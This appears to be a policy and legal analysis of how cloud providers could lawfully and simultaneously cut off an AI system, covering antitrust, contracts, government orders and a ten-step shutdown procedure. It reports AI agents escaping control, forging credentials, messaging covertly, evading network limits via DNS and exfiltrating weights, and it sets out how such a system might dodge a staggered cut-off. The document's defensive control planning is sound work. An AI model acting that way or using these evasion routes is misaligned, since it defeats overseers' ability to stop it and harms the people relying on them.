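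A court might decline to apply the per se rule even to the pact, since judges sometimes hesitate to condemn a type of arrangement they have little experience with. The providers would improve their chances by suspending the account for a few hours instead of terminating it, and by letting someone who does not compete with the developer choose the target. If some signatories sold rival models and the developer's denial proved true, the pact would be very hard to defend.

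Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause effective but also prove that an agreement exists. An agreed cut-off time and a penalty for holdouts would make a pact between cloud providers work better, but they would probably also be the first evidence used against it in a lawsuit.

The ranking would stay the same for a stolen copy in a thief's account, but all four risks would be much lower.

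### European law

A cut-off that affects customers in Europe could also come under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. The article also covers "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement, so merely telling a rival about a plan to suspend a customer, and when, could be risky. An agreement is exempt if the companies prove that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than is necessary, and does not eliminate competition in much of the market. A short, narrow suspension that could work only if every host took part would most easily meet the requirement to restrict no more than is necessary, but whether preventing a catastrophe counts as economic progress is less certain.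 The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Existing protections

In April 2014, the US Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not obstruct companies' legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. According to Mondaq, the statement focuses on technical material, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, rather than sensitive commercial information about prices, output, costs or customers. File hashes and hostnames clearly count as technical material, but account identifiers are harder to classify because sharing them reveals a company's customers to its competitors.

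The statement describes only how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law, so it does not bind state authorities or private plaintiffs. Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act lets private companies exchange cyber threat indicators or help each other for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law, but it does not protect boycotts.

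The 2015 act would probably cover a warning that hackers had stolen a model's weights, since that is an ordinary cyberattack. It is less certain that the act would cover a warning that a model had escaped by itself. Just Security argues that the act does not cover the new AI risks. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the act protects the sharing of relevant research between AI developers, but recommends an explicit exemption.

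Congress originally set the act to expire on 30 September 2025, let it lapse, and revived it that November until the end of January 2026. It is uncertain whether it was still in force in late 2026, so a company would have to check before relying on it in an emergency.

Two other sources of protection would help less. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. Felstead notes that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. A cut-off would also hardly count as research. The Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement.

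Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it views a specific plan. The process often takes months, according to Just Security, so it is too slow to help once an AI system is already spreading. It could work well for a standing plan that providers write in advance. The letter would not prevent a private lawsuit, though it might help persuade a judge.

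### The 2026 bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would come closer to a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from legal liability for specified conduct if they meet certain conditions. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it on 23 July 2026. It does not appear to have become law by mid-November, when the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still debating whether there should be an exemption.

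The bill lists six kinds of AI security risk. The most relevant is that an AI system could substantially reduce the ability of those responsible for it to control, "disable, or terminate" it. A system that has taken over its developer's accounts fits this description. The list also includes systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and vulnerability to unauthorised access, which includes the copying of weights. Unauthorised access counts only if it benefits China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or creates a substantial risk of another listed harm.

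This list has no item for a developer that could switch its model off but refuses because it disputes the danger. Nobody has lost the ability to disable the model in that case, so the providers would have to prove that it threatened infrastructure, helped create weapons or fell under another item. They could do so for many of the worst dangers, but their case would rest on the same facts that the developer disputes.

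The first of the bill's two protections for cooperation covers exchanging information or assistance about a listed risk. It explicitly does not permit boycotting, so providers could use it to share indicators but not to agree on a cut-off.

The second clause covers agreements to reduce a listed risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use or development of AI. The ban on boycotting applies only to the first clause. A joint cut-off limits the use of an AI system, and the second clause does not require the system to belong to the companies making the agreement. On a literal reading, the bill would therefore protect a joint cut-off.

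A court might read the clause more narrowly. Just Security describes it as protecting companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI, which suggests it covers developers holding back their own products. Courts also tend to interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a judge may hesitate to read "otherwise limiting" as permitting a boycott. Suspending a whole account is a further problem because it also stops harmless models and ordinary software. Naming the suspension of computing services in the bill would remove most of this doubt.

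The companies must also prove that they acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. A GPU cloud with no AI model of its own could probably do so. A hyperscaler would have to convince the court that weakening a competitor had played almost no part in its decision, and a single email from a sales manager suggesting otherwise could undermine the defence.

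Before limiting the AI system, the providers must send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. There is no waiting period, and the department does not have to approve the plan. In principle, the providers could email the notice at 1:59 pm and cut off compute at 2 pm. Prepared forms and an agreed list of signatories would make this workable even in a fast-moving emergency.

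The notice must describe a specific risk, so a general notice filed years in advance would probably not count. If the system moved to another host during the emergency, the new provider would have to join, and the original notice might not cover that provider. The safest approach would be to write the notice to cover every copy of the target system at any provider that joins, and to send an update each time one does. The notice would be exempt from public-records requests, which reduces the chance of a leak but does not protect against an intruder who can read the providers' email.

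Even a valid notice would not guarantee protection from the government. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies, and would win if their actions were reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if they meant well. A cut-off that left one large host running might meet that test if it pushed the system somewhere less secure. The bill covers only antitrust law, so a customer could still sue for breach of contract.

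### The waiver dispute

A separate debate about slowing AI development brought antitrust law into the news in autumn 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers coordinate the pace of their work, and wrote that some of the safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

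Current and former antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic to an exemption. Mondaq reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the combination to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products and that AI was not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, also thought existing law was sufficient, but he offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

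Industry critics Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance or faster business review letters. One expert pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want treble damages and an injunction. The complaint cites public statements and press reports but no leaked documents, and it does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. It treats the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to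 proceed without one as evidence of intent. The allegations are untested, but they could make a cloud company's lawyers nervous about asking for permission in public. The 2026 bill would reduce that worry for formal notices, because it restricts their use to the government's own injunction cases.

A slowdown and a cut-off raise different legal problems. Developers that agree to slow down limit their own future products, which looks like a restriction on output across a whole market and could affect every customer. If cloud companies cut off one system, other models stay on sale, but the harm falls on one business, which then has a strong reason to sue. The officials were sceptical about a slowdown and might treat a cut-off differently. Kanter's view that safety cooperation is already lawful would help providers that only share warnings, but he was not discussing an agreement to drop a customer.

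Woodward's offer could help cloud providers if he extended it to them. Before an emergency, they could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a written plan that limits joint action to stolen copies and systems that have escaped their developers' control. If the department objected, the providers would at least know to rely on separate decisions, contracts or a government order.

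## Acting under contract or government order

Cloud providers can avoid most of the antitrust risk if each cuts off the customer under its own contract or a government order. Contracts generally allow a provider to suspend a dangerous customer at short notice, but they don't require it to. A government order can require every provider to act by the same deadline. In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market within hours, but it gave the order to their developer, not to the cloud providers that hosted them.

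### What standard contracts allow

The hyperscalers publish standard terms for customers that have not negotiated their own. The table summarises the long-standing suspension clauses in AWS's customer agreement, Google Cloud's terms of service, and Microsoft's subscription terms and acceptable-use policy. Providers revise these documents often, so anyone planning a cut-off should check the current text.

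| Provider | Grounds most relevant to an AI system | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | A security risk to AWS or any third party; possible fraud or legal liability; breach of the agreement | None beyond the notice of suspension itself |
| Google Cloud | Possible harm to Google's services or other customers; suspected unauthorised access by a third party; a legal requirement | None |
| Google Cloud | Other breaches of the acceptable-use policy | 24 hours to correct the breach |
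| Microsoft Azure | Breach of the acceptable-use policy; a need to prevent unauthorised access to data | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately |

AWS has the broadest clause because a risk to any third party can trigger it and AWS decides whether the risk exists. A credible warning that a customer's AI system was attacking hospitals would be enough, even if AWS's own machines were safe. Google could treat the same attack as a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but the customer would normally have 24 hours to correct it. Google could suspend the developer's accounts immediately if an intruder had taken them over. Lawyers might argue about whether a developer's own model counts as a "third party" when it takes over the accounts.

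A stolen copy of a model is the easiest case, since the thief is breaking the law and has probably lied about its identity. The hardest is a model that an evaluator considers dangerous but that has not yet harmed anyone. Its developer may not have broken any rule, so the provider would have to rely on a general contract clause about risk.

Parler's 2021 lawsuit against AWS included a contract claim as well as an antitrust claim. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. The judge pointed to other provisions that let AWS immediately suspend a customer in breach, and noted that Parler had not denied being in breach.

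In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's data. It acted about seven weeks after the first article, and the newspaper reported that the unit had moved the data within days of that article. A provider can therefore act on an outside warning without inspecting a customer's files, but a public warning gives the customer time to move its data.

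The standard terms also limit what a wrongly suspended customer can recover. They broadly exclude lost profits and cap damages at about a year's fees for the service. For a start-up, the cap could be lower than the cost of a lawsuit. Anthropic's AWS contract averages about $10 billion a year, so the same cap would protect AWS much less.

Different notice periods would also make it hard for providers to act simultaneously. If AWS suspended the target system immediately and Google gave its customer 24 hours to correct a breach, the system would have a day to move its work. Each provider could choose to use the clause that lets it act fastest, but its contract would not require it to.

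### What large customers negotiate

A company that commits tens of billions of dollars will almost certainly negotiate its own terms. It might insist on a longer notice period, narrower grounds for suspension, or a call between senior executives before the provider acts. It might also want higher damages if the provider suspends it without good reason. Most of these contracts are confidential or published with important parts redacted, so an outsider cannot assume that the standard clauses apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

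GPU clouds also publish standard terms, but these matter less for the largest AI customers. According to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus, 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts, under which customers generally pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. Lambda's deal with Anthropic is also far from an ordinary online sign-up. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily against its customer contracts, so suspending a major customer could also cause trouble with its lenders.

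A developer could agree to an emergency clause with each host in advance. For example, the clause could let the host suspend the developer's account for 48 hours, without liability, if a named evaluator reported that the developer had lost control of its model. To guard against a false all-clear, the developer should not be able to withdraw its consent during those 48 hours. Naming the same evaluator in every contract would bring back some of the antitrust risk, though less than a pact between the hosts would. The clause would not cover a stolen copy in somebody else's account, where the provider's ordinary terms would apply.

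### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. It was for general use, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

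Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Refusing would have been risky because the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon reportedly warns senior officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
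| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's own service starts rejecting one user's requests to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

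The 9:59 p.m. time comes from Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script's last successful request was at 9:58 p.m., about four and a half hours after the directive arrived. It tested only one user's access, and others may have lost theirs earlier or later.

AWS sold Fable 5 through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, so Anthropic needed AWS to withdraw the model there. In a notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), AWS said that Anthropic had requested the change and that Anthropic's other models were unaffected. The notice appeared 33 minutes before Willison lost access through Anthropic, but it does not show exactly when Bedrock stopped serving the model.

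The withdrawal also reached Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry, since Anthropic later promised to re-enable access on both. GitHub (2026), a Microsoft subsidiary, suspended Fable 5 in all versions of its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June and kept other Claude models running. These companies could remove one model without shutting down whole accounts because they sold it as a named product rather than only renting out the machines it ran on.

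Some downstream businesses were unprepared. GitLab's incident report *Duo* (2026) describes users getting errors when they selected Fable 5 until engineers removed it from the menu. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might still be sending requests to a suspended model through model aliases, automatic fallback rules or secondary platforms, and needed to check these as well as the obvious connections.

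### Amazon's warning

The finding behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, which was Anthropic's host, investor, customer and competitor. They had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. It is less clear who started the conversation, because Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. The same article includes conflicting accounts of what followed. Officials told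 the *Wall Street Journal* they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly received a 90-minute deadline, without prior notice of any national security threat.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it narrow. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

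Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little capability that attackers could not get elsewhere. The government may have had other evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He did not publish that evaluation.

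Amazon's behaviour suggests how a host might handle a real emergency. It apparently took its concerns to the government and kept selling Fable 5 until Anthropic asked it to stop. That avoided a direct conflict with a major customer. It also left the decision to officials, who could act without first giving Amazon's competitor a chance to respond publicly.

### A withdrawal that depended on the developer

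The June case shows that a government can get a cooperative developer to take a commercial model off several clouds in an evening. Commerce sent the order to Anthropic, which then sent requests to the companies selling its models. If an intruder or the model had controlled Anthropic's systems, those requests might never have gone out, or the clouds might have had reason to distrust them.

The directive also did not require anyone to switch off every copy. It only restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic's US employees could in principle have kept running them. A system pursuing its own goals could therefore continue after its last customer lost access. The case also did not test how quickly a shutdown could work against resistance. Four and a half hours was fast for a product recall, but it could be too slow against agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July.

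Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler said that other departments review licence applications but do not necessarily review these letters.

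It is doubtful whether the law allowed this use. Export controls cover technology that leaves the country, and can also cover technology released to a foreigner inside it. Giving somebody a model's weights fits that description reasonably well, but a user who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls.

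The government could argue that access to a model allows distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because under export rules, giving a foreigner in the US a program's machine-readable code does not count as an export merely because someone might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's authority plausible on its face, particularly for weights and dangerous outputs. He is more critical of the procedure and calls the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts.

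An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A company that received a similar letter in an emergency would probably comply before challenging it, so legal doubts about Commerce's powers might not slow a cut-off much. They could matter more if the government wanted to keep a model offline for months.

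### The supply-chain-risk designation

The government had already pressured Anthropic through the companies that did business with it. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the designation required the military to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work.

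Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had first announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the military, so applying this literally could have forced all three to stop hosting Anthropic at once, although nobody had claimed that its models were out of control. The formal designation was narrower, and the three companies said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department.

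In late March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington, DC, declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in June, according to Rozenshtein.

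The dispute shows how a government could isolate one developer by threatening several cloud providers with the loss of other business. It also makes a genuine emergency order harder to trust. Some observers saw the June directive as further punishment, and Hegseth publicly celebrated it. A provider that received an order against Anthropic would have reason to ask whether it was a response to a technical danger or part of a political quarrel.

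### Powers that could bind several clouds

Governments could apply several existing powers directly to cloud companies, but they designed none of them for an AI system running on many clouds. The speeds in the table are estimates for an agency that already has its evidence.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Reach abroad | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | A risk that controlled technology reaches prohibited users | Hours | Covered exports, and re-exports between other countries | Later court challenge; little prior review |
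| US sanctions | A foreign threat under a declared national emergency | Hours to days | US companies worldwide; foreign ones only in some cases | Reports to Congress, annual renewal, court review |
| US voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A threat to national defence or preparedness | Months to prepare, possibly hours to use | Members only; no protection from foreign law | Review by antitrust officials, public notice, expiry after five years |
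| US emergency court order | Evidence of unlawful conduct and imminent, irreparable harm | Hours to days | Companies that US courts have power over | A judge's approval; usually 14 days if the target had no notice |
| UK emergency regulations | A threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Hours to days | UK only | Parliamentary approval within seven days; expiry after 30 |
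| EU AI Act measures | Failure to comply, or a serious systemic risk | Probably weeks | Developers supplying the EU market | A procedure set by law and review by EU courts |

Commerce could send an export-control letter to every relevant provider on the same day. This would work best if stolen weights were on their way to a foreign company, and poorly if an American thief were using American machines, because there might be no export. The November 2026 chip rule also does not give Commerce a general power to shut down an AI system.

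Sanctions could bind many companies with one announcement. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. An existing programme covers cyberattacks. If the Treasury sanctioned a foreign thief and its shell companies, American clouds would have to stop serving them. However, the Treasury publishes its sanctions list, so the listing would warn the operator as well as the providers.

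An AI system with no owner could fall outside the law. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction some of the software behind Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, because nobody could own or control it and it was therefore not property. Unlike that software, a rogue AI system would still be using somebody's accounts and machines, so the government would probably have to target the account holder instead of the AI. Harvard Law Review notes another obstacle to restricting model access under IEEPA, since the act protects the exchange of "informational materials".

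The Defense Production Act is the closest fit for a coordinated plan between rivals. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement in which companies prepare joint action for national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies following an approved plan get a defence against antitrust claims and, in an emergency, against some claims for breach of contract. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Much of the act needs periodic renewal, but the section on voluntary agreements is permanent.

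The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate companies making and distributing medical supplies. The first public meeting was in May 2020, and the agreement came about three months later, in August. Cloud companies would need to do that work before an emergency. They could publish the general rules but keep the target's name and the cut-off time confidential for as long as the plan and the law allowed. Joining the agreement would still be voluntary.

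A court order is slower than a letter but has a stronger check against abuse, because the government would have to present sworn evidence to a judge. The judge could act without first warning the target, and other companies might have to help carry out the order. Courts have issued such orders against botnets, but a judge would find it much harder to assess a disputed claim that a commercial model was dangerous than evidence that hackers were stealing bank passwords.

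### Bills before Congress

Most of the American proposals give new duties to developers, which would help if a developer were slow or unwilling to act but still in control of its systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

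The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that an operator offers to others, and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. These limits exempt small companies but could also exempt a dangerous new model that has not yet earned anything. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company uses only internally. July's break-in at Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so it might not have qualified. In late November the bill was still in committee.

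The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That could help against a developer that disputed the danger, but it would be less useful against a thief running an existing model, because the power applies to the developer's work.

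Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the developer decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it quickly in September, arguing that a broad requirement could affect everything from search engines to medical software. Paul's concern would apply even more strongly to an order to shut down a whole cloud account, which might contain all of those things.

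The Remote Access Security Act deals with cloud companies more directly. It would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate version would require the commerce secretary to brief Congress before issuing rules, and the authority would expire after ten years, according to PolicyRisk. Researchers at the think tank IAPS argue in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill concerns foreign access, so even a broader definition would not cover a domestic thief.

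### British and European powers

Britain's strongest existing option is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations if existing laws are insufficient and the measures are necessary and proportionate. Ministers could in principle use such regulations to order every provider with machines in the UK to stop an AI system. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it would probably hesitate to use them in response to a warning that experts disputed. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 would give ministers a more targeted power to direct regulated companies, including some data centres, when national security is at risk.

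The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Like the American directive, this power works mainly through the developer, but an order to withdraw a model would give European clouds a good reason to stop selling it.

A separate cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to the cloud providers themselves. It lets national authorities give large providers binding instructions, with deadlines, to prevent or remedy a security incident. This power could cover a system attacking other networks, but it is less clear that a dangerous model would count as an incident before it attacked anything. Most cloud companies are supervised by the EU country where they have their main European establishment, so a simultaneous cut-off could require authorities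 in several countries to issue matching instructions, each under its own national version of the law.

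## Carrying out the cut-off at the same time

Once each provider has a legal basis for acting, they must all stop the system before its operator can react. There seems to be no published procedure for this. The ten steps in the table are a proposal based on guidance for stopping AI agents inside one company and lessons from the July break-in and the botnet takedowns.

| Step | How failure would show |
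|---|---|
| 1. Fix the list of accounts | Copies keep running after every listed account has stopped |
| 2. Limit who knows | The system moves work or opens accounts before the agreed time |
| 3. Agree a time | Providers' logs show stops many minutes apart |
| 4. Block new accounts and outbound transfers | A very large file leaves a listed account |
| 5. Suspend workloads | Accelerators stay busy, or stopped jobs restart |
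| 6. Revoke credentials | Somebody logs in with an old key |
| 7. Preserve evidence | Investigators find missing logs or wiped machines |
| 8. Confirm the stop to the other providers | A provider reports a stop that its own meters contradict |
| 9. Watch for reappearance | A victim notices the system before any provider does |
| 10. Restore wrongly stopped customers | Innocent customers stay offline for days, or the system returns through a restored account |

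### Preparing in secret

Each provider draws up its own list of accounts from its records and the indicators in the warning. It can keep the list private, since no provider needs to know its rivals' customers to act against its own. The hard choice is whether to act on a partial list. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten providers has a 95% chance of having found every copy on its machines. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten lists are complete is only about 60%. The system keeps running while providers wait for complete lists, so a provider could set a deadline, suspend the accounts it is sure about, and keep investigating the doubtful ones.

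Secrecy can also hinder the cut-off, because an engineer on duty who doesn't know the plan may refuse an unexplained order to shut down a major customer. But if too many people know, the operator may hear of it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recounts METR's finding that in July about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly separate agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. If copies of the target system can communicate like that, a leak that reaches one copy may reach them all. The organisers could tell the companies with listed accounts first, then alert other providers and resellers only minutes before the cut-off so that those companies know to turn the system away.

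The cut-off time should be late enough for every provider to prepare but early enough to limit the risk of the plan leaking. The providers must also choose between a fixed time and a signal from a coordinator. With a fixed time, nobody has to send a message at the moment of cut-off, so an intruder who blocks the incident channel cannot prevent it. With a signal, the coordinator can hold off if the alarm proves false. A fixed time with an option to cancel has most of both advantages, provided that each company confirms any cancellation by telephone, since a forged one could leave half the copies running. For antitrust reasons, it is safest to have a government order set the time.

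### What a common start time changes

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the operator has a link that carries 10 gigabits per second. Suppose also that the operator notices the first suspension immediately, has a destination ready, and can use the link at full speed. The weights are 8 trillion bits, so sending them takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If ten providers each act at a random moment within the same hour, the expected gap between the first and last stop is nine-elevenths of an hour, or about 49 minutes. Ten random moments divide the hour into eleven intervals with the same average length, and nine of those intervals lie between the first moment and the last. A gap of 49 minutes is long enough to send the weights more than three and a half times. The chance that all ten providers act within 800 seconds of each other is about 1 in 95,000.

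| How the ten providers act | From first stop to last | Sent over a 10-gigabit link | Sent over a 100-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random within an hour | 49 minutes on average | 3.7 copies | 37 copies |
| At random within two minutes | 98 seconds on average | 12% of a copy | 1.2 copies |
| Last stop 35 seconds after the first | 35 seconds | 4% of a copy | 44% of a copy |

If every provider cut off compute within a minute either side of an agreed time, that would therefore prevent the copy on the slower link but probably not on the faster one. An operator could also reach 100 gigabits per second by having ten machines each send a tenth of the file over its own 10-gigabit link. These assumptions are generous to the operator, however, since a human thief might be asleep when the first account stops or have nowhere to send the file.

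If the weights are already stored with the other providers, the 13 minutes offer no protection, because the operator only needs available chips. A common start time matters even more in that case.

However, suspending the listed accounts at the same time does not affect copies that already exist elsewhere. If a thief saved the weights to a private disk a week earlier, ten simultaneous suspensions would leave that disk untouched. The thief would have to find new machines, so the cut-off would still cause some delay. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that AI systems can run on computing power outside US jurisdiction. She expects kill switches to help "to some extent, but not completely".

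### Closing the exits and stopping the work

The operator's best response to a suspension is to move the model's weights elsewhere, so providers should block weight transfers before they stop the workload or at the same time. National Law Review reports that October guidance from CISA, the NSA and NIST specifically identifies copied weights and unmonitored running of a model as ways for an agent to survive its removal.

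Blocking all outbound traffic early would stop the copying but alert the operator. A speed limit is less noticeable. If the provider capped the account at 100 megabits per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours to leave. Text answers to users are small and could continue, although the limit might be noticeable on a busy public service. The limit has to cover every route out. In September, an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions by using DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. DNS would be a very slow way to send a terabyte, but it could carry a warning to another copy.

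Providers must also decide whether to refuse all new rentals of accelerators for an hour or only those that match an indicator. A complete freeze would stop an operator from renting under a new name, and an hour's delay would do little harm to most honest new customers. A selective block avoids that delay but depends on indicators that the operator can change.

At the agreed time, each provider suspends the workloads, either by freezing the machines with their memory intact or by switching them off. Freezing preserves evidence and makes restoration easier, but it takes longer and could fail if the system has tampered with the controls. Switching off is cruder but more reliable. *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (The Indian Express, 2026) explains that data centres have backup systems that save workloads during an outage. These could restart the stopped jobs, so the provider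 must also disable its automatic recovery.

The security company CrowdStrike sells a tool that terminates an agent, prevents it from launching again and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. A cloud company would also need to do all three, preferably limiting network access first. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, a competing security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time.

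Providers should revoke credentials at the same moment as they suspend the jobs. If a provider revokes them earlier, the running jobs may continue and the operator learns that something is wrong. If it revokes them later, the operator can log back in and restart the jobs. Revoking every key in the account is the surest option, but it locks out honest staff who could help. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, suggests that customers give each agent workload its own identity on their cloud platform, so that they can revoke one without the others. That works if the system has used only its own identity. If it has forged new credentials with a stolen signing key, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the provider has to replace the signing key as well.

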